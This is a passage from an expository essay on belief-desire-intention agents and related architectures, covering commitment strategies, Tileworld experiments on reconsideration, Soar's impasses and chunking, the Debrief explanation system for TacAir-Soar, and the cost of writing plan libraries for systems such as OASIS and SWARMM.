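An agent can also examine its own intentions. In another example from the FAQ, an agent runs four copies of the same simple loop and prints its current goal, the plan's name, and the plan's source file and line number. It then lists its other three goals as waiting. Failure events include the type of error, the step that failed and its line number, so a programmer could quickly identify `use_tap` as the cause of the trouble in cycle 3.

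These records show which plan the agent chose, but a printed intention stack does not list the other applicable plans. To find out why the robot went to the tap, someone would have to take its beliefs from cycle 3, work out which plans were applicable then, and apply the selection function by hand. This is feasible with five plans, but it requires the version of the program that was running at the time, since a programmer may have reordered the plan library afterwards.

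### Jason in 2025 and 2026

Jason is still maintained, though on a small scale. The newest version in its release notes is 3.3, from February 2024, which can run thousands of agents at once by using a lighter kind of Java thread. According to Jason's *Releases* page, version 3.0, from 2021, introduced plans inside other plans and conditions for dropping a goal. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the latest change to Jason's code to 16 December 2025. It also lists 238 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like, a modest number for software with such a long history.

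Recent evidence of AgentSpeak's use comes mainly from research. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) generates plans in AgentSpeak and names Jason as a well-known implementation. Other researchers have moved to newer tools. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) describes JaKtA, a framework in which programmers write beliefs, goals and plans in Kotlin, a language common in Android development. They can use ordinary Kotlin editors, whereas Jason has its own syntax and, since version 3.2, no longer comes with an editor.

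## When an agent should keep or drop a goal

The greenhouse robot deleted its goal of a moist tray when a plan finished, although it still believed the tray was dry. Theorists had already proposed a stricter rule, under which an agent keeps a goal until its beliefs about that goal change in a specified way. The rule has several versions, all easier to write in logic than to build into an interpreter.

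### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), describe how committed an agent is by stating when it can drop a goal. Their main device is the persistent goal. In simplified notation, an agent has `p` as a persistent goal if three statements are true of it:

```
GOAL(later p)
BEL(not p)
GOAL(later p)  UNTIL  BEL(p) or BEL(never p)
```

Cohen and Levesque say an agent has `p` as a persistent goal if it wants `p` to become true, believes that `p` isn't true yet, and will keep wanting it until it believes either that `p` is true or that `p` never will be. They define an intention as a persistent goal to act in a certain way.

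The agent may drop the goal only because of a belief about `p`. A robot with the persistent goal of a moist tray must keep that goal even if water becomes expensive or a more useful job turns up. It may drop the goal if a faulty sensor leads it to believe that the soil is wet. Cohen and Levesque call this commitment fanatical. They also describe a weaker, "relativized" kind, in which the agent may also drop the goal when it believes that another stated condition holds, such as the customer having cancelled the seedlings.

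### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In their 1991 logic, Rao and Georgeff applied the same idea to intentions. They defined three strategies, which differ in what ends the commitment:

```
blind:          keep the intention until  BEL(p)
single-minded:  keep the intention until  BEL(p) or not BEL(p is possible)
open-minded:    keep the intention until  BEL(p) or not GOAL(p is possible)
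```

Suppose a library robot is in the basement looking for an atlas a reader requested. Its intention is for the reader to have the atlas.

| What the robot learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A librarian has already given the reader the atlas | may stop | may stop | may stop |
| The library pulped its only copy last year | must go on | may stop | may stop |
| The reader has cancelled the request, so there is no longer a reason for the goal | must go on | must go on | may stop |

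Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, so the open-minded robot may stop when it learns that the atlas has been pulped. The same requirement applies to intentions, so as long as the blind robot intends to deliver the atlas, it has to believe that it can, whatever the catalogue shows.

Another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms rules out endless postponement by requiring an agent to give up every intention eventually. A blind agent may give one up only when it believes it has succeeded, so Rao and Georgeff can prove that it will eventually believe this. In the case of the pulped atlas, that belief would be false. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, and they admit that real agents often don't satisfy this assumption.

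Rao and Georgeff also concede that these theorems are less useful than one would like. The results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and for the single-minded and open-minded agents they depend on conditions outside the agent's control. They therefore prove a further theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and, after each one, still believes that success is possible. They think it reasonable to expect this of an agent "in a world free of surprises", but BDI agents were meant for worlds where surprises happen.

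The single-minded strategy is also slightly weaker than Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. If the catalogue lists the atlas as missing, the robot may be unsure whether anyone can find it. A single-minded robot may then stop, because it no longer believes success is possible. A robot with a persistent goal has to keep looking until it believes success is impossible.

Rao and Georgeff don't claim that their three strategies cover every realistic agent. They find one mixture particularly interesting, an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such an agent can change its goals but won't reconsider a method once it has chosen one.

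### Goals that describe a state

An interpreter can apply these rules only if it can compare the goal with the agent's beliefs. This requires a declarative goal, which describes a state of the world and counts as done when the agent believes that the state holds. In GOAL, a language developed by Koen Hindriks and colleagues, the agent has a separate store of such goals. The interpreter deletes a goal as soon as it follows from the agent's beliefs. It deletes a goal for being unachievable only if the programmer writes a rule for that, so a GOAL agent is blindly committed by default.

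Winikoff and colleagues dealt with both cases in CAN, a language they published in 2002. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, explain its central construct, which has three slots: a success condition, a program to run and a failure condition. A version for the greenhouse would be:

```
Goal( moist(tray1),  !water(tray1),  no_water )
```

The robot doesn't start if it already believes that the tray is moist or that there is no water. If rain comes through an open roof and wets the tray while the robot is filling its can, the goal succeeds and the robot drops the rest of the plan. If the water runs out, the goal fails. If the plan finishes and the robot still believes the tray is dry, it tries again.

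This fixes part of the problem with the blocked spout. The robot would no longer treat the goal as met after tipping the can. But it would keep filling and tipping, because it treats the goal as impossible only when the programmer's failure condition is true, and that condition doesn't mention the spout.

Programmers can also use a goal's failure condition for reasons other than impossibility. Sardina and Padgham adapt an example from Rao in which an idle robot adopts the goal of cleaning a dirty room, with `HasWork` as the failure condition. Other work gives the robot a reason to stop even though it could still clean the room, as in open-minded or relativized commitment. Someone reading the goal's entry can see that `HasWork` will end the goal but may have to guess why.

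Even so, the entry is much more informative than a procedural goal and easier to edit. In AgentSpeak, changing `moist` to `soaked` made the attempt fail at once. In the CAN version, the owner could make that change in the success condition and leave `!water(tray1)` alone. The robot would then water the tray repeatedly until it believed the soil was soaked, provided it could detect this.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

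The logics specify when an agent may drop a goal, but they don't account for the time it takes to check whether those conditions hold. The designer still has to balance wasted deliberation against missed opportunities, as with the 1988 filter override.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had introduced a year earlier. In the original Tileworld, an agent pushes tiles into holes to score points while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that an agent's performance depended on how fast the world changed and how often it reconsidered.

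Pollack, who co-wrote the 1988 design, credits them with showing that filtering out options that conflict with existing goals can help an agent. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, she repeated the experiment in a more complex Tileworld. Her agent also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles, and it earned more points when a tile's shape matched the hole. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps for each combination. She measured effectiveness, a normalized version of the agent's score.

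The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate Pollack reports. The difference was statistically significant at rates from 3 to 50, but not in the slowest world (rate 1) or the fastest (rate 60). She calls the difference "not enormous". In slow worlds, the agent has few new options to filter out and usually enough time to think about them. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking hurts the agent more, and commitment becomes more valuable. Beyond a certain rate the advantage shrinks again, because the agent completes so few tasks that each missed opportunity matters more.

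Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), give figures for bold and cautious agents in a simpler Tileworld, where an agent scores by reaching a hole and there are no tiles to push. Their settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the grid | 20 |
| Points for each hole | 10 |
| Lifetime of a hole | 240 to 960 time steps |
| Interval between new holes | 60 to 240 time steps |
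| Rate of change (relative to the agent's speed) | 1 to 80 |
| Time to make a plan | 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps |
| Length and number of runs | 15,000 time steps, 25 runs |

Schut and Wooldridge define effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective up to a rate of change of about 28, and the cautious agent was more effective above that. The bold agent's advantage at lower rates is a little odd, since reconsidering took no time. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it matches the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan in a world that rarely changes.

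When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most. It made a new plan after every move, so it spent about four-fifths of its time planning. This helps reconcile the result with Pollack's, in which commitment was never a disadvantage. Her agents had to spend time on deliberation, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did best only when planning took no time, or little enough to be worthwhile in a fast-changing world.

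### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge state a crossing point only for free planning, because their main interest was a third, adaptive agent that decides for itself when to think again. Before each move, it estimates whether deliberating would be worth more than taking the next step of its plan. In Tileworld, this comes down to a short rule. The agent keeps going if

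*distance to its chosen hole* < *average distance to a square* / *estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated*

and otherwise reconsiders. For example, if the average distance is 10 squares and about two holes have probably appeared, the agent carries on toward a hole 4 squares away but reconsiders if the hole is 7 squares away.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both others at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent and made far fewer moves. But Schut and Wooldridge gave it the statistics on how often holes appear and kept them fixed. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to learn them.

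The adaptive agent became less committed as its world changed faster, as one would expect. It also became less committed as planning took longer, which is more surprising because Bratman treated the time and effort that thinking takes as a reason to think less often. Schut and Wooldridge attribute this to the fact that more can change while the agent is making a long plan, so the plan is more likely to need revision.

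All three agents store the same kind of intention, a hole to head for. An observer can't tell from this intention whether the agent will switch to a closer hole if one appears. To predict this for the adaptive agent, the observer would also need the rule and the current estimate of new holes.

### The same intention in different interpreters

BDI languages have a similar problem, because most interpreters don't implement the commitment strategies defined in BDI logics. Sardina and Padgham illustrate this with an agent that wants to quench its thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottles of water.

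An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole intention, including the goal of quenching its thirst, because it can't take the next step. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda, since the soda goal has neither succeeded nor met its failure condition. In Jason, the outcome depends on whether the programmer wrote a suitable failure plan. The intention to quench thirst could look the same in each agent's memory, so an observer couldn't tell from reading it when the agent would give up.

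Declarative goals alone didn't solve this problem either. According to Sardina and Padgham, agents in CAN and its successor CANPLAN sometimes pursue goals they have already achieved, because the cycle that runs the whole agent doesn't update all of the agent's active goals.

They respond with a revised language, CANPLAN2. In each cycle, the agent executes a step of one intention and takes in new events. It then checks its active declarative goals and drops any whose success or failure condition it now believes is true. If a plan is stuck, the agent switches to another usable plan, first for the subgoal and then for the goal above it. If there is none, it waits. The thirsty agent therefore gives up on soda and buys water.

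Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no active goals that it believes achieved or failed, it will have none at the end of every later cycle, whatever the environment does. This brings Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment much closer to a program, because the property follows from the rules for running the agent. It is still an approximation, because an agent drops an unreachable goal only if the programmer's failure condition covers the reason the goal is unreachable.

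The rules for stuck plans don't help with the blocked spout either, because the robot can always tip the can. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that an agent may overcommit when it always has a plan it can execute but none of its plans achieves the goal. Their proof leaves out procedural goals, for which they see no clear way to define single-mindedness because the program doesn't record what the goal is for.

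Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge used the existing AgentSpeak language to write reusable groups of plans that reproduce several commitment strategies, including the blind and single-minded ones. A programmer can choose a strategy for each goal, but an observer has to recognise the pattern in the plan library to know which strategy applies.

The same choice arises for language-model agents, which can drift from a stated goal. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends that ordinary code, rather than the model, control when an agent adopts, keeps and revises a plan. The agent should follow its plan through checked steps unless a defined trigger occurs, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or excessive risk. Nowaczyk illustrates this with an imaginary agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. An operator could read the triggers before the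 agent starts work. The Tileworld results suggest that how readily the agent should reconsider its plan would vary between fleets, depending on how fast the vehicles' condition changes and how long the model takes to produce a plan.

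## Soar and its simulated pilots

If a Jason agent has no applicable plan for a goal, it fails, and if it has several, it takes the first one in the program. A Soar agent treats both situations as gaps in its knowledge and creates new contexts to reason about how to fill them. These contexts stack up in its memory as it runs, so anyone who inspects the stack will find some that a programmer planned and others that exist because the programmer left something out.

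*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar as a fixed set of building blocks for agents, modeled on the human mind. Programmers add the knowledge for each task, mostly as if-then rules. Soar has been in use since 1983, and John Laird, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has worked on it for about 40 years. The opening page of Soar's manual, *Introduction*, gives 9.6.5 as the current version.

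### Rules, operators and preferences

Soar's working memory contains the agent's perceptions, current goals and intermediate results. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird explains that each element has an identifier, an attribute and a value. For example, `(S1 ^location hall)` gives state S1 the location "hall". Every element connects to a state, directly or through other elements. The agent starts with a single top state.

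The agent acts by selecting operators. An operator can be an internal step, such as adding two numbers, or an external one, such as driving forward. Separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it and apply it. In Laird's example, an agent has to build a tower of blocks in a certain place. One rule proposes moving a block from the top of another block to the table, a second rejects the move if the block already belongs to the tower, and a third sends the command to the motors. All rules that match the situation fire in parallel, so the agent has to choose between operators but never between rules.

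The rules influence that choice through preferences:

| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The operator is available |
| Reject | The agent should not select it |
| Better, equal | How it compares with another operator |
| Best, worst | Its value without a comparison |
| Numeric | The future reward the agent expects from it |

The decision cycle has five phases:

1. New perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory.
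2. Rules describe the situation and propose and evaluate operators, until no more rules fire.
3. A fixed procedure filters the proposed operators by their preferences and selects one if the preferences settle the matter.
4. Rules apply the selected operator.
5. Soar sends any commands to the motors and other modules.

A proposal lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. If a robot's rule proposes driving forward when the path is clear, the proposal disappears once an obstacle comes within range. Soar also repeats the selection procedure while it applies an operator, and drops the operator if another has become preferable. PRS, by contrast, normally keeps the means it has chosen. Soar can reconsider this often because each check only involves matching rules. Laird says real-time behavior requires a cycle of about 50 milliseconds, which Soar achieves even with millions of items in long-term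 memory.

Soar can use reinforcement learning to adjust its numeric preferences for operators according to the rewards that follow. These numbers affect the choice of operator only when the other preferences don't determine it, so a programmer can forbid collisions with an ordinary rule and let the robot learn how fast to approach an object. Someone inspecting the agent can read the number, but not why the operator led to rewards in the past.

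### A robot at two doors

The agent reaches an impasse when the selection procedure can't settle on a new operator. This can happen when no rule has proposed an operator, when the preferences leave a tie or contradict one another, or when the same operator stays selected. In the last case, the agent usually lacks rules for carrying out the operator, although it may just be waiting for a slow action to finish.

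Suppose a delivery robot is in a hall and has to reach an office. A rule proposes moving into each adjoining room. In simplified notation, the top state is:

```
S1   location    hall
     target      office
     doors       hall-kitchen, hall-library,
                 kitchen-pantry, library-office
     proposed    O1 move to kitchen
                 O2 move to library
```

Both operators are acceptable, but no rule compares them. Soar therefore creates a substate, which is a new context with its own preferences and a link to the state above it:

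```
S2   superstate  S1
     impasse     tie between O1 and O2
```

The robot also has general planning rules that respond to ties. They propose trying out each move in imagination, starting with the kitchen. The imagined kitchen leads only to the pantry, but the imagined library has a door to the office. A planning rule then marks O2 as "best" in S1, which resolves the impasse. Soar selects O2 and deletes S2, including the imagined rooms.

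When the substate produces its result, Soar also learns a new rule from it, a process known as chunking. It traces the result back through the rules that led to it and finds the elements of S1 on which the result depended. Those elements become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action:

```
IF     the target is room T
       and an operator would move the robot to room R
       and room R has a door to room T
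THEN   that operator is best
```

The next time the robot is in this position, the rule fires in the second phase of the cycle and prevents the tie, so the robot no longer has to simulate anything. The rule doesn't include the kitchen because the result didn't depend on it.

The robot has now selected "move to library", but it has no rule that gets it there in one step. This is another impasse, so Soar creates substate S3, where rules propose smaller operators. A table stands in the way, and the robot could pass it on either side. Without a rule for choosing a side, it reaches a further tie:

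```
S1   selected    move to library
S3   impasse     no rule applies "move to library"
     proposed    pass table on left, pass table on right
S4   impasse     tie between left and right
```

If somebody pushes the table against the right-hand wall at this point, the proposal to pass on the right disappears. Only one operator is left, so Soar selects it and deletes S4, even if the robot was still comparing the two sides.

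### Which parts of the stack a programmer named

S3 resembles a subgoal in AgentSpeak. A programmer named the operator "move to library" and wrote rules for its parts, but Soar has no plan body that lists those parts in order. Laird points out that how the operator is divided into parts depends on the knowledge available while the agent runs, so a reader can't look up the division in the program beforehand.

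S4 exists because nobody wrote a rule for passing tables. Soar produced the label "tie" itself, and the entry describes a gap in the robot's knowledge, not an outcome the robot should bring about in the world. Researchers have called such entries both "subgoals" and "substates". Laird prefers "substate" because any information about a subgoal is only part of what the state contains. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know the agent's goals, because a printout of a "goal stack" could give S3 and S4 the same status.

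During a tie, Soar makes the agent's choice easier to inspect than the BDI systems do, because the person can see both options and that the agent has no basis yet for choosing between them. Jason would have taken the first plan without indicating that the choice was arbitrary, and PRS would have picked at random unless a metalevel procedure applied.

Chunking then removes some of this visible reasoning. On its first trip, the robot compares the rooms in S2, where a person can watch, but on the second it makes the same choice without a substate. A programmer can still print the learned rule, but has to know which of many rules to look for. Soar's record of past experience doesn't help much, because it stores snapshots of only the top state. It would show that the robot selected the library, but not the comparison in S2.

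The learned rule can also hide an assumption. Laird says the current version of chunking produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but that reasoning may be unsound. According to *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995), chunking can preserve inductive steps as well as deductive ones. If the robot had guessed in S2 that the library door was unlocked, the new rule could rely on that guess without marking it as one. This matters more in recent hybrids of Soar and language models. *CogRec* (2025) describes an agent that sends its impasses to a language model and uses chunking to store the answers as permanent rules. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

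Even the robot's main goal has no special status in Soar. Laird notes that working memory has no predefined structure for goals, so `target office` works as a goal only because the programmer's rules test it. The attribute could have any name, as long as the rules used the same one. The programmer also has to write the rule that detects whether the robot has arrived.

Editing the goal works well in this example because the learned rule has a variable for the target. If the owner changed `office` to `pantry`, the rule would send the robot to the kitchen. A rule that always favored the library would still favor it after the change.

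### TacAir-Soar

The largest Soar agents simulated military pilots. Between 1992 and 1997, researchers developed TacAir-Soar for jets and propeller planes. They also built a companion system, RWA-Soar, for helicopters. Laird wrote in 2022 that TacAir-Soar had more than 8,000 rules. The agents flew alongside people and other simulated forces in training simulations.

*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird et al., 1999) attributes TacAir-Soar's novelty mainly to its scale and its combination of many abilities. The system could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions, communicate with people, track the situation around it and accept new orders in flight. It flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the Synthetic Theater of War 1997 (STOW), a continuous 48-hour training exercise. By 1999, it was also in use at the Oceana Naval Air Station and at an Air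 Force laboratory in Mesa, Arizona.

This is stronger evidence of practical use than Georgeff and Ingrand's tests of PRS on simulated faults, because the agents had to keep working through a large exercise that other people were using for training. But an aircraft can complete its mission even if its pilot misread the situation, so completed flights can't show whether the agents acted for sensible reasons. W. Lewis Johnson, a researcher at the University of Southern California, worked on this problem several years before STOW. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) argues that a simulated pilot is hard to validate by watching it, because its behavior depends on how it assesses the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment.

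### Questions for a simulated pilot

Real pilots describe their flights and justify their decisions in a debriefing after each mission. Johnson's system, Debrief, let TacAir-Soar do the same. A user selected a type of question in a window and pointed to an event or statement, and Debrief answered in English with diagrams.

In Johnson's example, a fighter is patrolling when its radar detects an unknown aircraft, or "bogey". An E2C, a plane that scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter shoots it down and resumes its patrol.

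The user asks for a summary of the mission, then selects the statement that the pilot started using its weapons and asks why. Debrief gives several reasons, including that the pilot had already chosen an intercept path and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. It also reports that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown toward the bogey to reduce the distance. When the user asks about the rules of engagement, Debrief answers that the pilot knew the bogey was hostile, had identified it electronically and had confirmation from the E2C.

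Johnson did not want to produce such answers from a list of the rules that had fired. More than 6,000 fire in a typical run, and he thought that explanations based on them contained too many programming details. The agent couldn't examine its own rules either, since Soar deliberately prevents this, in imitation of people's limited insight into their own memory. Debrief instead experiments on the pilot's decision after the flight:

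1. During the mission, Debrief records each decision that a programmer has marked as explainable, along with what has changed in working memory since the last recorded event.
2. When the user asks about a decision, it reconstructs the pilot's working memory at that point.
3. It runs TacAir-Soar's rules on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, and checks that the pilot makes the same decision.
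4. It removes one attribute of the situation and runs the decision again. If the pilot now selects a different operator, the attribute mattered and Debrief can give it as a reason.
5. It repeats this for other attributes. If a significant attribute has parts of its own, it tests those too.

The decision to use weapons required seven of these altered simulations. Two established that the bogey mattered, and five identified its relevant properties. Chunking kept the number low. After the first simulation, Soar learned a rule that the pilot would use its weapons during an intercept if:

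- the bogey was the primary threat and the pilot knew it to be hostile;
- the pilot had contact with the bogey;
- the rules of engagement allowed an attack;
- the pilot had chosen a path for the intercept.

If Debrief removes an attribute that the learned rule doesn't mention, the rule still fires, so Debrief doesn't need to run a new simulation. The rule can also help explain a similar decision later. In this case, chunking makes an agent easier to understand because it briefly summarizes the conditions behind a decision and leaves out how the pilot's own rules reached it.

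The method's answers come from running the rules that control the pilot, so a programmer doesn't have to write a separate account of the pilot's reasons, which could be plausible but wrong. However, most of the conditions in the learned rule describe the bogey, and none gives the mission's purpose. The closest is the name of the task, "Intercept". A user who asks why the pilot attacked learns which conditions led to the attack, but may still have to infer the goal it served.

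Debrief could also get the reasons wrong. It saved the situation only after the pilot had selected an operator, and by then the operator might have changed the situation. If the replay didn't produce the same decision, Debrief recalled the preceding situation and searched for a combination of the two that did. The pilot might never have been in that combined situation.

Johnson also points out that Debrief can miss a reason that consists of something being absent. If a pilot fired because no friendly aircraft was nearby, Debrief might have no attribute to remove. Programmers could work around this by storing a value such as "unknown" for missing information. They also had to specify which attributes Debrief should record, so it could not cite a factor they had left out.

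Removing attributes one at a time creates another problem, which Johnson does not discuss. Suppose the pilot's rules accepted either electronic identification or a report from the E2C as proof that the bogey was hostile, and the pilot had both. Removing either one would not change the decision, so Debrief would count neither as a reason.

By 1994, Debrief had more than 1,700 rules of its own and usually added between 500 and 1,000 learned rules in a session. It could describe or explain 66 types of event, in fights against one or two opponents. Johnson showed its explanations to fighter pilots in the US Naval Reserve, who found them extremely helpful for checking the agent's behavior and gaining confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so Johnson let users ask why the agent held a belief. He does not report how often the explanations were correct.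 This matters because the pilots could judge whether a reason made tactical sense, but had no independent way to tell whether the agent had acted on it.

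## What it cost to write and maintain plan libraries

TacAir-Soar needed more than 8,000 rules to fly its missions. Developers of BDI agents faced similar work, because a BDI agent can normally act only through plans that someone has put in its library. Three Australian projects from the 1990s give some idea of the effort involved, although their developers published much more about the designs than about writing the plans.

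### OASIS at Sydney airport

At Sydney airport, a controller called the Flow Director decided the order in which aircraft landed and kept to it by asking pilots to change speed, take a longer or shorter path, or circle. In good weather, up to 60 aircraft could land in an hour. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes how OASIS advised the Flow Director. OASIS had one agent for each aircraft and five shared agents, including one that worked out the landing order and one that predicted the wind.

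In their example, three aircraft are due to reach a single runway at 1:01, 1:02 and 1:03, but they must land at least three minutes apart. OASIS recommends that the first speed up and land at 1:00, and delays the others to 1:03 and 1:06. The total delay is four minutes, compared with six if the first aircraft keeps to 1:01. The second aircraft then passes a radio beacon a minute late, so its agent raises the recommended descent speed from 280 knots back to the usual 300 so the aircraft can still land at 1:03.

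Ljungberg and Lucas print the plan that checks for such deviations. In plain words, it reads:

```
trigger:  the aircraft has arrived at a checkpoint
context:  the agent has an estimated arrival time and a limit
body:     difference = actual time - estimated time
          if difference <= limit, stop
          if difference > limit, construct a new plan
```

As printed, this plan responds only to late aircraft. An aircraft that arrives ten minutes early gives a difference of −10, which is below any positive limit, so the agent does nothing. That could matter because an early aircraft may get too close to the one ahead. Ljungberg and Lucas may have simplified the plan for publication, but anyone can find the gap by reading these few lines.

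By 1992, the team had worked on OASIS for two and a half years. The team included staff of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute and two people from Australia's Civil Aviation Authority. In simulation, the program could handle a sample of Sydney's peak traffic, 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. The team had to write down many of the controllers' working habits. For example, Flow Directors give speeds in steps of 10 knots and don't normally slow an aircraft down after asking it to speed up.

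Neither Ljungberg and Lucas nor Rao and Georgeff give the number of plans in OASIS. A plan count would also leave out much of the work of building the system, because the agent that ordered the landings used a search algorithm and the aircraft agents relied on performance data for each type of aircraft.

According to Rao and Georgeff, OASIS ran alongside the controllers on live radar data in the 1995 trial, with up to 70 or 80 agents at once. *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, a short description of the project, calls the system a prototype. Lucas and Goss still called it a prototype in *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation* (1999).

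Two conventional programs for the same job were already in daily use in 1992. COMPAS, written in Fortran and C, served Frankfurt, and MAESTRO, written in Ada, served Orly near Paris. Both did less than OASIS, since they considered only one runway. COMPAS also gave less detailed instructions and didn't monitor whether aircraft kept to the sequence. Still, an airport could get useful advice on landing order without a BDI agent.

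### SWARMM and JACK

SWARMM simulated air missions for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO). Its builders included Rao, Gil Tidhar and Andrew Lucas, who had also worked on OASIS. According to Lucas and Goss, SWARMM was the first application to organise BDI agents in teams. Its plan library therefore had to cover how pilots communicate and coordinate as well as how they fly.

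Lucas and Goss don't say how many plans SWARMM had either. They judge it a success and report that it encouraged DSTO to commission further simulations. One was BattleModel, intended for studies of a new early-warning aircraft. Another was a land combat demonstration that used dMARS, a C++ successor to PRS.

Lucas and Goss also write that trainees using older simulations quickly learned the few things a simulated opponent could do, and then practised predicting the software instead of practising their military skills. Such an opponent may have an applicable plan in every situation and still be useless for training, because it has too few plans to choose from. Lucas and Goss expected BDI agents to behave more richly, but report no experiment with trainees.

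JACK was a commercial platform for BDI agents, written in Java and sold by Lucas's company, Agent Oriented Software. DSTO, a government research organisation, was using it to develop a decision-support system for army commanders, in which JACK was to manage the collection of information for working out what an enemy might do. The system was still under development in 1999, and Lucas and his co-author Simon Goss, who worked for DSTO, give no library size or results. DSTO evidently found JACK worth trying, but this doesn't show that it saved anyone money. Both men also had reasons to present JACK favourably, since Lucas sold it and Goss's employer was using it.

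The platforms also changed quickly. OASIS began on a version of PRS written in Lisp, which its developers planned to replace with a C++ system. JACK, written in Java, followed by the end of the decade. Anyone who wanted to keep an old library presumably had to translate it, even if the procedures it described hadn't changed.

### How a library fails

The greenhouse robot's small library shows the main kinds of failure. Suppose a pane in the roof breaks. If the robot has the goal `!repaired(roof)` and no plan for it, the goal fails and Jason reports an error. But if the robot only comes to believe `broken(roof)`, and no plan has that belief as its trigger, nothing happens. This is normal in AgentSpeak, since most beliefs don't need a response. A program can list the goals that lack plans, but it can't determine which of the beliefs without plans should have had one.

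A plan may also have the wrong context. The `tap` plan's context, `mains_on`, is too broad because it remains true when the valve is stuck. The shuttle's rule for finding a bad sensor had the same defect, since it also applied when the sensor with the normal reading was the faulty one. A context that is too broad leads the robot to do the wrong thing. Programmers usually respond by adding conditions, which may make the context so narrow that the robot stays idle when it could act. If the barrel's pump freezes one winter, a programmer might add `not frost` to the `barrel` plan. After someone installs a heater next to the pump, the robot will still not use a full barrel on a frosty day.

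Two plans can each be correct and still undo each other's work. Suppose one plan opens the roof vents when the air is too humid, and another closes them when the air is too cold. On a cold, damp morning, the robot opens the vents, closes them when the temperature falls, and opens them again when the humidity rises. Every plan finishes successfully, so a failure log would not record the problem.

This limits a benefit that Rao and Georgeff claim for plan libraries, that developers can add plans without modifying the existing ones. The text of the existing plans can stay the same, but their effects may change. A library of 100 plans contains 4,950 pairs of plans that might interfere with each other, and the next plan adds another 100. Most pairs will be harmless, since a plan for feeding seedlings has little to do with the roof vents, but someone still has to know which ones aren't.

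Retries can make matters worse. Suppose the watering can has a hole and loses all its water on the way to the tray. The barrel holds 40 litres and the can takes 8, so a robot that keeps retrying will empty the barrel in five trips, leaving no water in it for the other trays. OASIS handled repeated difficulty better. An aircraft's agent first tried to adjust its plan, but if no adjustment could meet the landing time, it asked the sequencing agent for a new time. This worked because the agent could calculate when its goal was out of reach. The greenhouse robot would need a sensor or a count of failed trips to detect that.

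### How many plans are enough

Suppose the robot's morning routine depends on ten true-or-false conditions, such as whether the mains water is on, whether there is frost and whether the vent motor works. A programmer who wrote a separate plan for every possible situation would have to write 2¹⁰, or 1,024, plans, and each additional condition would double the number.

Plans rarely need to mention every condition, so one plan can cover many situations. A plan whose context specifies three of the ten conditions applies in 2⁷, or 128, situations. Adding a fourth condition halves that to 64. Correcting a plan by adding a condition therefore makes it safer but leaves more situations for other plans to cover.

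Subgoals reduce the work further. Suppose the routine has five subgoals (water, heat, ventilate, light and feed the seedlings), and each depends on two of the ten conditions. Each subgoal has four cases, so the programmer needs at most 20 plans, plus one for the whole routine. The subgoal plans can combine in 4⁵ ways, again 1,024.

Default plans can cut the number almost in half. For each subgoal, the programmer writes one plan for a special case and one that applies otherwise.

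| Design of the library | Plans for ten conditions | Plans for eleven conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A separate plan for every situation | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Five subgoals with a plan for every case | 21 | 25 |
| Five subgoals with one special plan and one default each | 11 | 12 |

The last column applies if the new condition affects only one subgoal and, in the last row, needs only one more special plan.

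BDI agents also benefit from choosing plans late. The robot can use the same 21 plans even if the mains supply fails while it is heating the greenhouse.

However, the savings depend on the subgoals being independent. Heating and ventilation aren't, as the cold, damp morning shows. If the right way to do either depends on all four of their conditions, the programmer has to consider 16 combined cases instead of two sets of four. Default plans can also hide gaps in the library. If every subgoal has a default, the robot never reports that it lacks a plan, but the default may be wrong in a situation the programmer didn't foresee, such as watering seedlings when the pipes are frozen. A count of the situations with an applicable plan would still show complete coverage.

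### What people measured

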